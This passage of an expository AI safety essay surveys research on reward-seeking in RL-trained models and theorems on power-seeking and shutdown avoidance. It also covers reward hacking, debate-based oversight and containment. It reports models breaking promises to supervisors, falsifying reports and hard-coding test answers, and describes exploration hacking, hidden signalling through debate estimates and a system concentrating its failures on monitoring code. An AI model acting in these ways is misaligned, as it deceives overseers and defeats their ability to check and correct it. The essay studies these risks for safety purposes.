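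They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then write code, and the difference in how often they use single quotation marks shows whose preference influences them more. The preferences have to conflict because, when the documents described only one party, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A shift towards the grader's preference could then have been an attempt to please the users.

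Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of the run that trained OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. For each stage, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence relative to each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest stages, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. If later models had simply absorbed the documents better, those results should have changed as well.

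A second test set honesty against finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to complete the job. Here is how often it broke its promise after reading that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
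| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the model would break its promise, and at the late stage it multiplied them by about 68. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly.

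The method did pick out two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short tasks, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, but found no such effect when comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents many times, so they had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents needed more work. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

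The o3 results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of Turner's view, that there is little reason to expect models to care about reward. They also fit the prediction that more training makes models care about reward more. But they don't show that o3 was approaching an optimal policy, because a model can aim at reward and fail to get it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, then wrongly concludes that following instructions earns the reward. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding expected test answers, but are still somewhat incoherent about it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do about equally well in training, and that these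 motives carry different risks.

### Which traits spread

Several policies can earn the same reward, so predicting which one training produces requires a theory of how training changes the policy. The most promising candidates use ideas from evolutionary biology. The Price equation relates the change in a population's average trait to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. When the equation is applied to training, the population is the model's possible answers, and reward replaces reproductive success.

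*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small policy trained by GRPO. The reward depends only on the quality of an action, but some actions have a trait that the reward ignores. The trait spreads when it correlates positively with quality and declines when it correlates negatively, as the equation predicts. If none of the available actions has the trait, it can't spread, however well it would have been rewarded. A convergence theorem assumes that this last case doesn't occur.

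The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar calculation for a full-scale language model. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to both the fraction of answers that show it and their average advantage in reward. A rare behaviour therefore starts slowly even if it is much better than the alternatives, just as the one-in-a-billion option did. The calculation forecasts these gains using only the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and the advantage that the reward function gives each behaviour. The report finds that, across 318 training runs, this forecast is more accurate than assuming that the initial behaviours persist.

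*Steepest Paths First* (2026) also makes its predictions from the starting model. It calculates how training should first change the length of a model's answers, and explains why changing the prompts and the length limit can make answers get shorter instead of longer. Consistent with this, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, report that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a language model learned earlier. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, find that a model's parameters change along a nearly straight path that can be predicted from the early stages of training.

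When two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting point matters even more. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can complete a coding task in a happy or a distressed state and gets the same reward either way, so every mixture of the two is optimal. But the more common behaviour gets reinforced more, so training can turn a slight initial tendency into a strong one. Training history also affects what agents do in new surroundings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They suggest that salient features are one driver of the goals the agents pursued there.

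Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, with total computation fixed, training on more varied tasks will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward.

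Suppose a run has 10,000 batches spread evenly over 1,000 types of task, and each type has its own trick for scoring well. Each trick gets reinforcement from 10 batches, while a general habit of working out what the grader wants could get it from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that enough task variety lets the general habit win out over the tricks, even if it starts out very rare. The variety needed follows a power law, so each tenfold reduction in the habit's starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. A commenter on the paper notes that this works only if what the model learns about graders on one type of task carries over to others. Perhaps it carried over in o3 and not in Olmo, but nobody has shown that.

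These models partly support reasoning from the optimum. Behaviours that earn more reward tend to spread, so it makes sense to ask which ones those are. But the result of training also depends on how common a behaviour was to begin with, how large its advantage is, and how long training lasts, all of which the optimum leaves out. Two runs with the same optimal policy can therefore end with different trained models, and developers may stop both long before either reaches that policy.

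Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, also predicts which solutions a network prefers, but its predictions depend on the amount of data. It describes a Bayesian learner that prefers regions of parameter space with a lower value of n·L + λ·ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complicated the region is. If one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 50, the learner prefers it until n reaches about 55,000, then switches to the more accurate one. The full expansion has further terms, including one that stays bounded as n grows and contains any difference in prior weight between the regions. In 2023 Joar Skalse criticised researchers who use the theory to explain why neural networks generalise. He argued that almost any reasonable learner ends up with the right answer given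 unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. That depends on whether the functions they favour resemble the ones found in the real world, which a low λ doesn't establish. The criticism is sound when applied to explanations of generalisation, but weaker against the use of λ as a measurement, since researchers can estimate it for an actual network and watch it change during training.

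### Does almost every goal favour staying switched on?

Turner himself co-wrote the best-known theorems about optimal policies in AI safety. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), he and four colleagues define the power of a state as the discounted reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state that leaves many options open therefore has more power than a dead end. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

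A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of 99 others. Each final state gives a fixed reward per step for ever, and the agent cares only about the long run. Shutting down is optimal only if its final state has the highest reward of the 100. For any reward function where that is true, there are 99 ways to swap the shutdown state's reward with another state's, and each gives a reward function for which staying on is optimal. So at least 99 per cent of the reward functions related by these swaps make staying on optimal, leaving ties aside.

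The result depends on the agent caring about the long run. Suppose the other 99 states are ten steps further away than shutdown, with no reward on the way, and the final rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ, staying on is then optimal for a fraction 0.99·γ¹⁰ of reward functions. This is 98 per cent when γ is 0.999, 90 per cent at 0.99, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 0.1 per cent at 0.5. The further away the other states are, the closer to 1 the discount factor has to be. If they are 1,000 steps further away, even a factor of 0.99 makes staying on optimal for only about one reward function in 23,000.

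During training, a language model gets no reward for anything that happens after the task ends, so it isn't in the regime where the theorem is strongest, even though developers often don't discount rewards within a task. The theorem would apply only if the model had learned a goal that extends beyond the task, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the other assumption, optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that turns parameters, such as a reward function, into a choice. They call the procedure retargetable if changing the parameters can redirect it from one outcome to many others. An agent that picks at random among all the final states it finds good enough is far from optimal, but in the example it still shuts down only 1 per cent of the time, on average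 over the swaps. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that shuts down regardless of its reward function, because that program is not retargetable.

Retargetability is a much better premise for an argument about real systems, because experimenters can test it by changing the reward, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Turner seems to agree, as he later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper but still stood by the 2022 one. Companies easily train the same network to write code, give medical advice or play games, which suggests that large models are highly retargetable, at least over outcomes that training can reach.

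Both theorems count reward functions that differ by a rearrangement of rewards among outcomes, but a developer chooses a reward function on purpose and may well choose one of the rare exceptions. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address this problem in 2023. They assume that training gives an agent one of the goals that fit its training rewards, and prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This likelihood also comes from counting goals, so the result has the same weakness as the counting argument for schemers.

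### Pushing a flawed reward to its limit

Other theorems describe what happens when training optimises a reward that only approximates what people want. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this in 2024 for models whose training penalises KL divergence from an original model. They write the measured reward as V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the measurement error, and assume that V and X are independent.

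The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly. Suppose the chance is 1/t² for large t, so the error is heavy-tailed. A new policy could copy the original model except that, one time in a million, it gives an answer with an error above 10¹². This adds at least about a million to the average reward, yet the policy's divergence from the original model is only about 0.00006 bits and the average quality of its answers hasn't changed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. If the chance were 2^(−t) instead, a policy with the same small divergence could raise the average error by only about 0.01.

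The theorem proves that the disastrous policy exists, but ordinary training would have trouble finding it because the original model produces such an answer only once in 10²⁴ attempts. Training could reach the policy only if less extreme errors led to it step by step, or if it used a search method other than sampling.

With light-tailed errors, the policy that best trades reward against a penalty of β per bit multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to 2^((V+X)/β). This factor is the product of 2^(V/β), which depends only on the answer's quality V, and 2^(X/β), which depends only on the error X. Because quality and error are independent, the quality of the answers shifts exactly as it would if there were no error. Weakening the penalty therefore always improves average quality, without limit if quality has no upper limit.

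Kwa and colleagues then examined real reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They sampled text at random and, because random samples contain few extreme scores, also used an optimisation method to search for text with unusually high scores. The scores were consistent with light tails. This is useful evidence about the range they searched, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a heavier tail further out.

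Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose one answer in a thousand is flattering nonsense with a quality of −10 and an error of +20, while the others have qualities between 0 and 5 and no error. No error exceeds 20, so the tail is as light as possible. But the nonsense has the highest measured reward, so as the penalty weakens, the optimal policy ends up producing only nonsense. Reward models learn from human judgements, so low quality and high error go together in answers whose flaws people tend to miss.

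Earlier experiments suggest that some of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They fitted the large model's score with d·(α − β·d) when choosing the best of n sampled answers, and with d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method.

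Both formulas predict that enough optimisation makes the answers worse than they were at the start, whereas the light-tailed theorem predicts that they keep improving. The measured decline is good evidence against relying on the theorem, but what the formulas predict in the limit is an extrapolation, as with any fitted scaling law. For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks when n is about 1,400 and returns to zero when n is about 200 billion.

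A more recent paper, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, placed loopholes in four test environments, such as a score that the model could edit. In some cases the model's normal performance held steady or improved while it used the loophole more often. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once the model had learned them. A developer who waited for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed might therefore wait too long.

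A reward can also be accurate in every case and still favour the wrong policy on average. *TAP* (2026) studies agents that can either act on a request at once or first check whether it is safe. Acting at once does harm in only about 10 per cent of episodes. Suppose it earns 1 when the request is safe and 0 when it isn't, while checking first always earns 0.85. Acting at once is then optimal, with an average reward of 0.9 against 0.85, but over 20 requests it has an 88 per cent chance of doing harm at least once. Acting at once had the higher average reward on all three benchmarks in *TAP*. Untrained agents checked first in some episodes, but during training with GRPO they checked less and less often and became more dangerous. The direction of this change could be correctly predicted from the optimal policy, and the harm increased long before the agents reached that policy.

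## What do complexity-theory results prove about supervising a stronger AI?

A flawed reward is harder to avoid when the people who assign it can't tell whether the work is good. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors could neither do nor check unaided. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem requires, seems to offer hope, because some of its theorems show that a weak checker can verify the work of a far more powerful machine. But these theorems describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, and most assume that the powerful machines follow the best possible strategy.

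### Debate and the class PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. In their example, asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to the point where they disagree. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

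To analyse the idea, Irving and his coauthors replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes answers for the judge to check, together they can answer those in NP. If two sides debate optimally, and the debate's length is polynomial in the size of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponential time.

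One example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. When n is 200, this takes about 200 rounds. But an honest Alice has to know the count before the debate starts, and the fastest counting method that Irving and his coauthors cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 10³⁰ for this n. The theorem assumes optimal play and measures only the judge's work, so it leaves out the steps Alice takes to find the count.

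A polynomial number of rounds can also be impractically large. A debate of n¹⁰ rounds, where n is the question's length in bits, is polynomial, but a 1,000-bit question would take 10³⁰ rounds.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and said that whether debate works with people is an empirical question. They also worried about play that is only close to optimal, and about training that cycles. For example, two debaters might both learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that the first to lie again would win. In their one experiment, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and revealed six of its pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 per cent after a debate. The debaters searched thousands of possible continuations before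 each move, so the experiment tested near-optimal play in a very small game.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The gap between unlimited and real debaters soon caused problems. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, then found one they couldn't stop. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is false.

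Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. If the debate kept dividing the range this way, someone who could always identify the false claim would find a factor in about a thousand rounds. Since the honest debater can't do that, the dishonest one can answer every objection by asking where the mistake is.

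A judge could perhaps learn to distrust arguments about factoring. Dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones, because both were long and could fail because of one bad step. An honest argument already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a part to rule correctly. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error.

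Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result does not apply to realistic debaters. If the debaters can do only polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions that have a polynomial-length proof. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would let people verify arguments far too long for anyone to write down.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works within that limit and examines how much human effort debate can save. Debater A writes out every step of an argument. Debater B points to one step that seems wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. If people's judgements were perfectly consistent, one check would settle a debate of any length.

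Real people disagree, so the second version of the protocol treats each judgement as probabilistic. In the paper's example, A reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. A must estimate the fraction of people who would agree that the flaw exists, say three quarters. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with A's estimate.

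Small errors in many estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes there is a number K such that, if every judgement's probability shifts by at most x, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K·x. The number of human judgements needed is then O(K²), however long the argument is.

The protocol specifies the constant, and the judge takes 192·d²·ln 100 samples, where d is 150K. With K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements. At a minute each, they would take one person 38 years without sleep. Having people make every judgement in the argument once would take less work unless the argument called for more than 20 million of them. With K = 10, that threshold rises to 2 billion. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60 per cent chance of winning, and raising that to 99 per cent by majority vote takes roughly 130 debates.

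The judge needs so many samples mainly because it has to detect an error of about 1/600 in A's estimate, and the number of samples grows as the inverse square of that error. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a better analysis might greatly reduce them. But someone who read only that debate needs "a constant number" of human judgements would probably expect a much smaller number, such as five.

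Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the tolerance also lets a debater win with a correct answer while sending hidden information through small biases in its estimates. Suppose the true probability at every step is one half, and the debater shifts them all up by 1/700 to signal yes, or down by 1/700 to signal no. The judge would almost never object to a single step, but over a million steps, someone who counted the outcomes could read the signal correctly 99.8 per cent of the time. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for errors that persist across rounds, which narrows this channel but doesn't close it.

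### Making the debater estimate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring A to write everything down, which rules out the very long arguments that made debate attractive. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to allow such arguments again. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the subclaims probabilities, not find the false one. Alice earns a reward if she can say which probability is too high or too low.

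Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can also say that the overall conclusion is false, since it needs all ten subclaims, so hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice.

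Bob can also reject an honest argument this way. If Alice makes 1,000 true subclaims and her conclusion needs all of them, Bob can reject it even if he gives each subclaim a 99.9% probability of being true. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims has ρ = 1,000. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

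Stability affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. If an honest argument is unstable, Alice loses and the judge gets no answer. A dishonest Alice can't expect to gain, whether or not her argument is stable.

Prover-estimator debate greatly improves the training signal. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, an older recursive debate that chose its path at random would catch a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 2, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates before training gets a useful signal.

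The bound on computation is much worse. By the theorem, one debate needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η² calls to Alice's network, where q is the number of subclaims per level, d the number of levels, n the length of the question in bits and η the permitted error in the payoffs. With q = 10, d = 5, ρ = 2, n = 1,000 and an equilibrium in which Alice is right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is about 5 × 10²² calls if the hidden constant is 1, while the whole argument has only 100,000 steps at its lowest level. The bound falls below the number of steps only when there are about 58 levels, and so 10⁵⁸ steps. If ρ is above 3.2, it never does. In the drug example, where ρ = 4, the bound could fall below the number of steps only with at least 17 subclaims per level, and 2^(3q) would then exceed 10¹⁵.

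An upper bound like this doesn't show that a trained estimator would need so much computation, and an ordinary network might give good probabilities with very little. But the proof gives no practical way to find a good estimator. It constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because getting the truth takes exponential computation. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists but leaves open whether training would produce one.

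The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and became coauthors of the July 2026 version. Such a subtle mistake is a reason to value computer-checked proofs here, and another reason not to rest a safety argument on a single theorem.

### What happens in experiments

Experiments with language models have mostly tested an easier problem, in which the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one, while a weaker model acting as judge was right 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent without one. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that year that training the debaters against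 each other raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Zachary Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information.

These debates provide little evidence about obfuscation, because a debater who can quote the story can usually point to the sentence that proves the other side wrong. The debates were also short, and debaters did little to break claims down into subclaims. The best evidence that the predicted failure occurs is still the 2020 work with human debaters.

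Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that current models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can keep an argument going for hours. So the failure may be missing from today's tests because the debaters aren't yet good enough to produce it. Although he coauthored the prover-estimator paper, he also said there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that the problem would affect any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves.

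The judge may be a weak point too. The 2018 proposal warned that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that such biases undermine debate. The theorems don't cover this problem because they treat human judgement as the standard of truth, allowing at most for random variation. In their terms, a debater who exploits a bias everyone shares is playing optimally.

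### A research agenda built on asymptotic guarantees

In May 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its alignment team's research agenda. The agenda explicitly adopts asymptotic guarantees, which hold when resources such as training time, network capacity and the quality of human data are sufficient. The team wants to guarantee honesty first, because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and an honest system could at least say whether a plan was dangerous.

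The team wants such proofs because the alternatives look worse. Tests on current models may reveal little about much stronger ones, and a full formal proof that a particular network is safe may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise, which the team intends to combine with experiments and evidence about what happens inside models. I think this is a sensible use of a limit theorem, because the team doesn't treat the limit as a forecast and its agenda lists what else would have to be true.

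The theorems describe the equilibrium of a game, where neither player could do better by changing its own strategy, but they don't prove that training reaches it. According to the agenda, learning theory guarantees this only for problems with a convenient mathematical structure that neural networks lack, and existing theory predicts that obfuscated arguments will prevent debate from converging to honesty in some games.

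Another obstacle is exploration hacking. A debater might have a strong argument against its opponent's lie but never use it, so that training can't reinforce it. The scores would then level off, and the run would appear to have converged.

The team's safety case sketch for debate suggests some ways to detect exploration hacking. Developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's score hardly fell, that would be some evidence that she hadn't been exploration hacking, because a player that had avoided its best strategies should be easier to beat. But if Bob were holding back too, Alice's score would stay high whatever she had done. Developers could also sample many answers from a weaker, trusted model and see whether the best of them beat the debater's, but that works only for arguments the weaker model can find.

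### Where the theorem fits in a safety case

The sketch itself, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found near-optimal play | A proof that efficient players exist, and scores that have levelled off | No reliable test for exploration hacking |
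| Near-optimal play gives mostly correct answers | A theorem about the debate protocol | Shared human biases, and no evidence yet of stability |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the system's real work | Errors can do harm before the next update |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes | The system may coordinate its errors |

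Complexity theory mainly addresses the second row, and only part of it. The theorem is meant to show that a debate gives the same result as an enormous imaginary process in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The claim that this process would reach the truth is a separate one about people. Some true judgments, such as a researcher's sense that an experiment isn't worth running, may have no step-by-step argument to support them.

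In the first row, a proof that efficient players exist doesn't show that ordinary training can find them in a realistic time. Buhl and colleagues suspect that debate has "bad constants or exponents" here. A network may know something through pattern recognition that could take a huge argument to spell out in explicit steps. They leave the evidence blank for two claims, one about stability and one that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play, and conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

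Team members have since published more theory, including *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and others on how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 43 for a trillion gates. This bound is small and has no hidden constant, but it still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

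In June 2026 several members of the team joined researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus to found Resolution, a research organisation originally called Sequent. Resolution still wants asymptotic guarantees but says it doesn't aim to prove them for neural networks. Instead, it plans to make assumptions about training, prove what follows from them, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Irving said in his 80,000 Hours interview that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works for superintelligent systems, even in a toy setting.

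### Who chooses the hundred failures?

Even if all this succeeds and a system gives a wrong or harmful answer only once in a million outputs, it will fail 100 times in 100 million outputs. Learning theory usually treats such failures as random, but the agenda points out that a capable system might choose which outputs fail.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million outputs are critical, such as changes to the code that monitors the system. If the 100 failures fall at random, the expected number among the critical outputs is 0.001, but a system that chooses where to fail can put all 100 there. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a theorem that bounds the error rate can't distinguish between them. To make the expected number of failures less than 0.01, wherever they fall, the error rate would have to be below one in ten billion.

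Testing doesn't fill this gap. About three million consecutive outputs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million, but only if the tests resembled real use. A system that could recognise a test would pass the tests and fail later, in real use.

Whether 100 chosen failures are acceptable depends on how much harm one failure can do. In a low-stakes setting, as Christiano uses the term, a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of harm, so developers have time to notice errors and retrain the system. Buhl and colleagues try to create such a setting by running their research agent in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The agent sends out something like a research paper, which has to survive repeated debates about whether it is true, and then the developers reset the data centre. If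 the agent takes 100,000 actions in a run and its error rate is one in 10,000, it can take about ten bad actions. That may be tolerable if sabotage needs 50 bad actions, but not if it needs five. If the agent could somehow coordinate across resets, it could take 50 bad actions over five runs.

They also give a regret bound for the system while it is in use. If the loss from one decision is at most D and developers retrain after every k decisions, the total loss over T decisions is of order D·k·√T + D·ε·T, where ε is the error rate left after training. The second term dominates in the limit because it grows in proportion to T. But if the hidden constants are 1, k is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the second term overtakes the first only after 10¹⁸ decisions. At 100 million decisions, the leftover errors contribute 100·D and the delay in retraining contributes 10 million·D. So for any realistic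 period, retraining more often would tighten this bound far more than lowering the error rate would.

None of this helps if D is the loss of everything, because one error may be enough and retraining comes too late. The last two claims in the table therefore fail in a high-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues hope that the same methods could be applied to proposed actions before the system carries them out. They also suggest that people may be less likely to misjudge the worst errors, so the errors they miss would tend to be minor. That is plausible for crude attacks, but a system looking for errors that people would miss has good reason to look for serious ones. Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, and they think the sketch is best used for an early system that does alignment research under tight restrictions.

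### Does undecidability rule out containment?

Results that hold in the limit can also make people too pessimistic. In "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argue that no algorithm can reliably stop a superintelligence from harming people. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will halt.

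No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. If one could, we could take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when P halts, so the algorithm could tell us whether any such P halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The undecidability proof is correct, but it is about a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program, with no limit on how long the program runs. Developers don't need such a checker, because they can refuse to run anything they can't show to be safe, though this means rejecting some harmless programs. They can also ask whether a program will cause harm in the next hour, which is decidable if they can simulate the program and its surroundings for that hour. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009,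 a team proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that restricted versions of the problem are the basis of formal verification, the field that seL4 comes from. Their pessimism depends on the further assumption that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Simulating even the next hour of such a system might be hopeless, but that would be because of the computation required and our ignorance of the world, neither of which the halting problem addresses. Better reasons to worry than undecidability are that a large neural network is unlike seL4 and that nobody knows how to write a specification of "harm" for one.

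### How much agreement does alignment need?

Aran Nayebi proves a different type of negative result in a 2026 AAAI paper. He models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, both people and AI systems, must reach approximate agreement on M objectives. He shows that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. More intelligence doesn't help, because the limit is on communication. Nayebi calls this a "no free lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values in an AI system is intractable.

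For one person and one AI system with 1,000 objectives and an ε of 1 per cent, the bound is about 27,000 bits with the constant set to 1, or roughly a page of text. With a million objectives it is about 3 megabytes, less than a phone photograph. If all 8 billion people took part, 1,000 objectives would require more than 10²³ bits. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle if everyone has to agree with everyone else about everything, but not if one company wants its model to follow a short list of rules. It is also a worst case. Real objectives overlap, so learning that a person doesn't want to be injured also provides information about thousands of other objectives.

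A lower bound doesn't show that a page of text is enough. Nayebi's other results suggest that the amount needed can be much higher, because it also depends on how many situations the agents have to consider. He argues that when the number of situations is large and the training sample is finite, some reward hacking is inevitable. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a billion cases, a million random samples have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. But testers can search for dangerous situations instead of sampling at random, as Nayebi recommends.

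Nayebi presents his theorems as a guide to what is feasible, and his title refers to "practical pathways" as well as barriers. He advises choosing a small number of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would be worst. In a 2025 paper on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off), he proposes five objectives in strict order of priority, starting with deference to humans. He also uses the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that has been tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. He then shows that for a fixed number of future steps, a randomised test can certify safety in polynomial time.

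## How far can a measured scaling trend be extended?

A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements of how performance changes with model size, data or computation. Forecasters extend it from systems that people have already built to larger ones, whereas people using a theorem about limits must guess how a system behaves at sizes they can build. Many predictions about when AI will become dangerous, and whether its supervisors will keep up, depend on how far a scaling law holds beyond the data.

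### The Chinchilla formula

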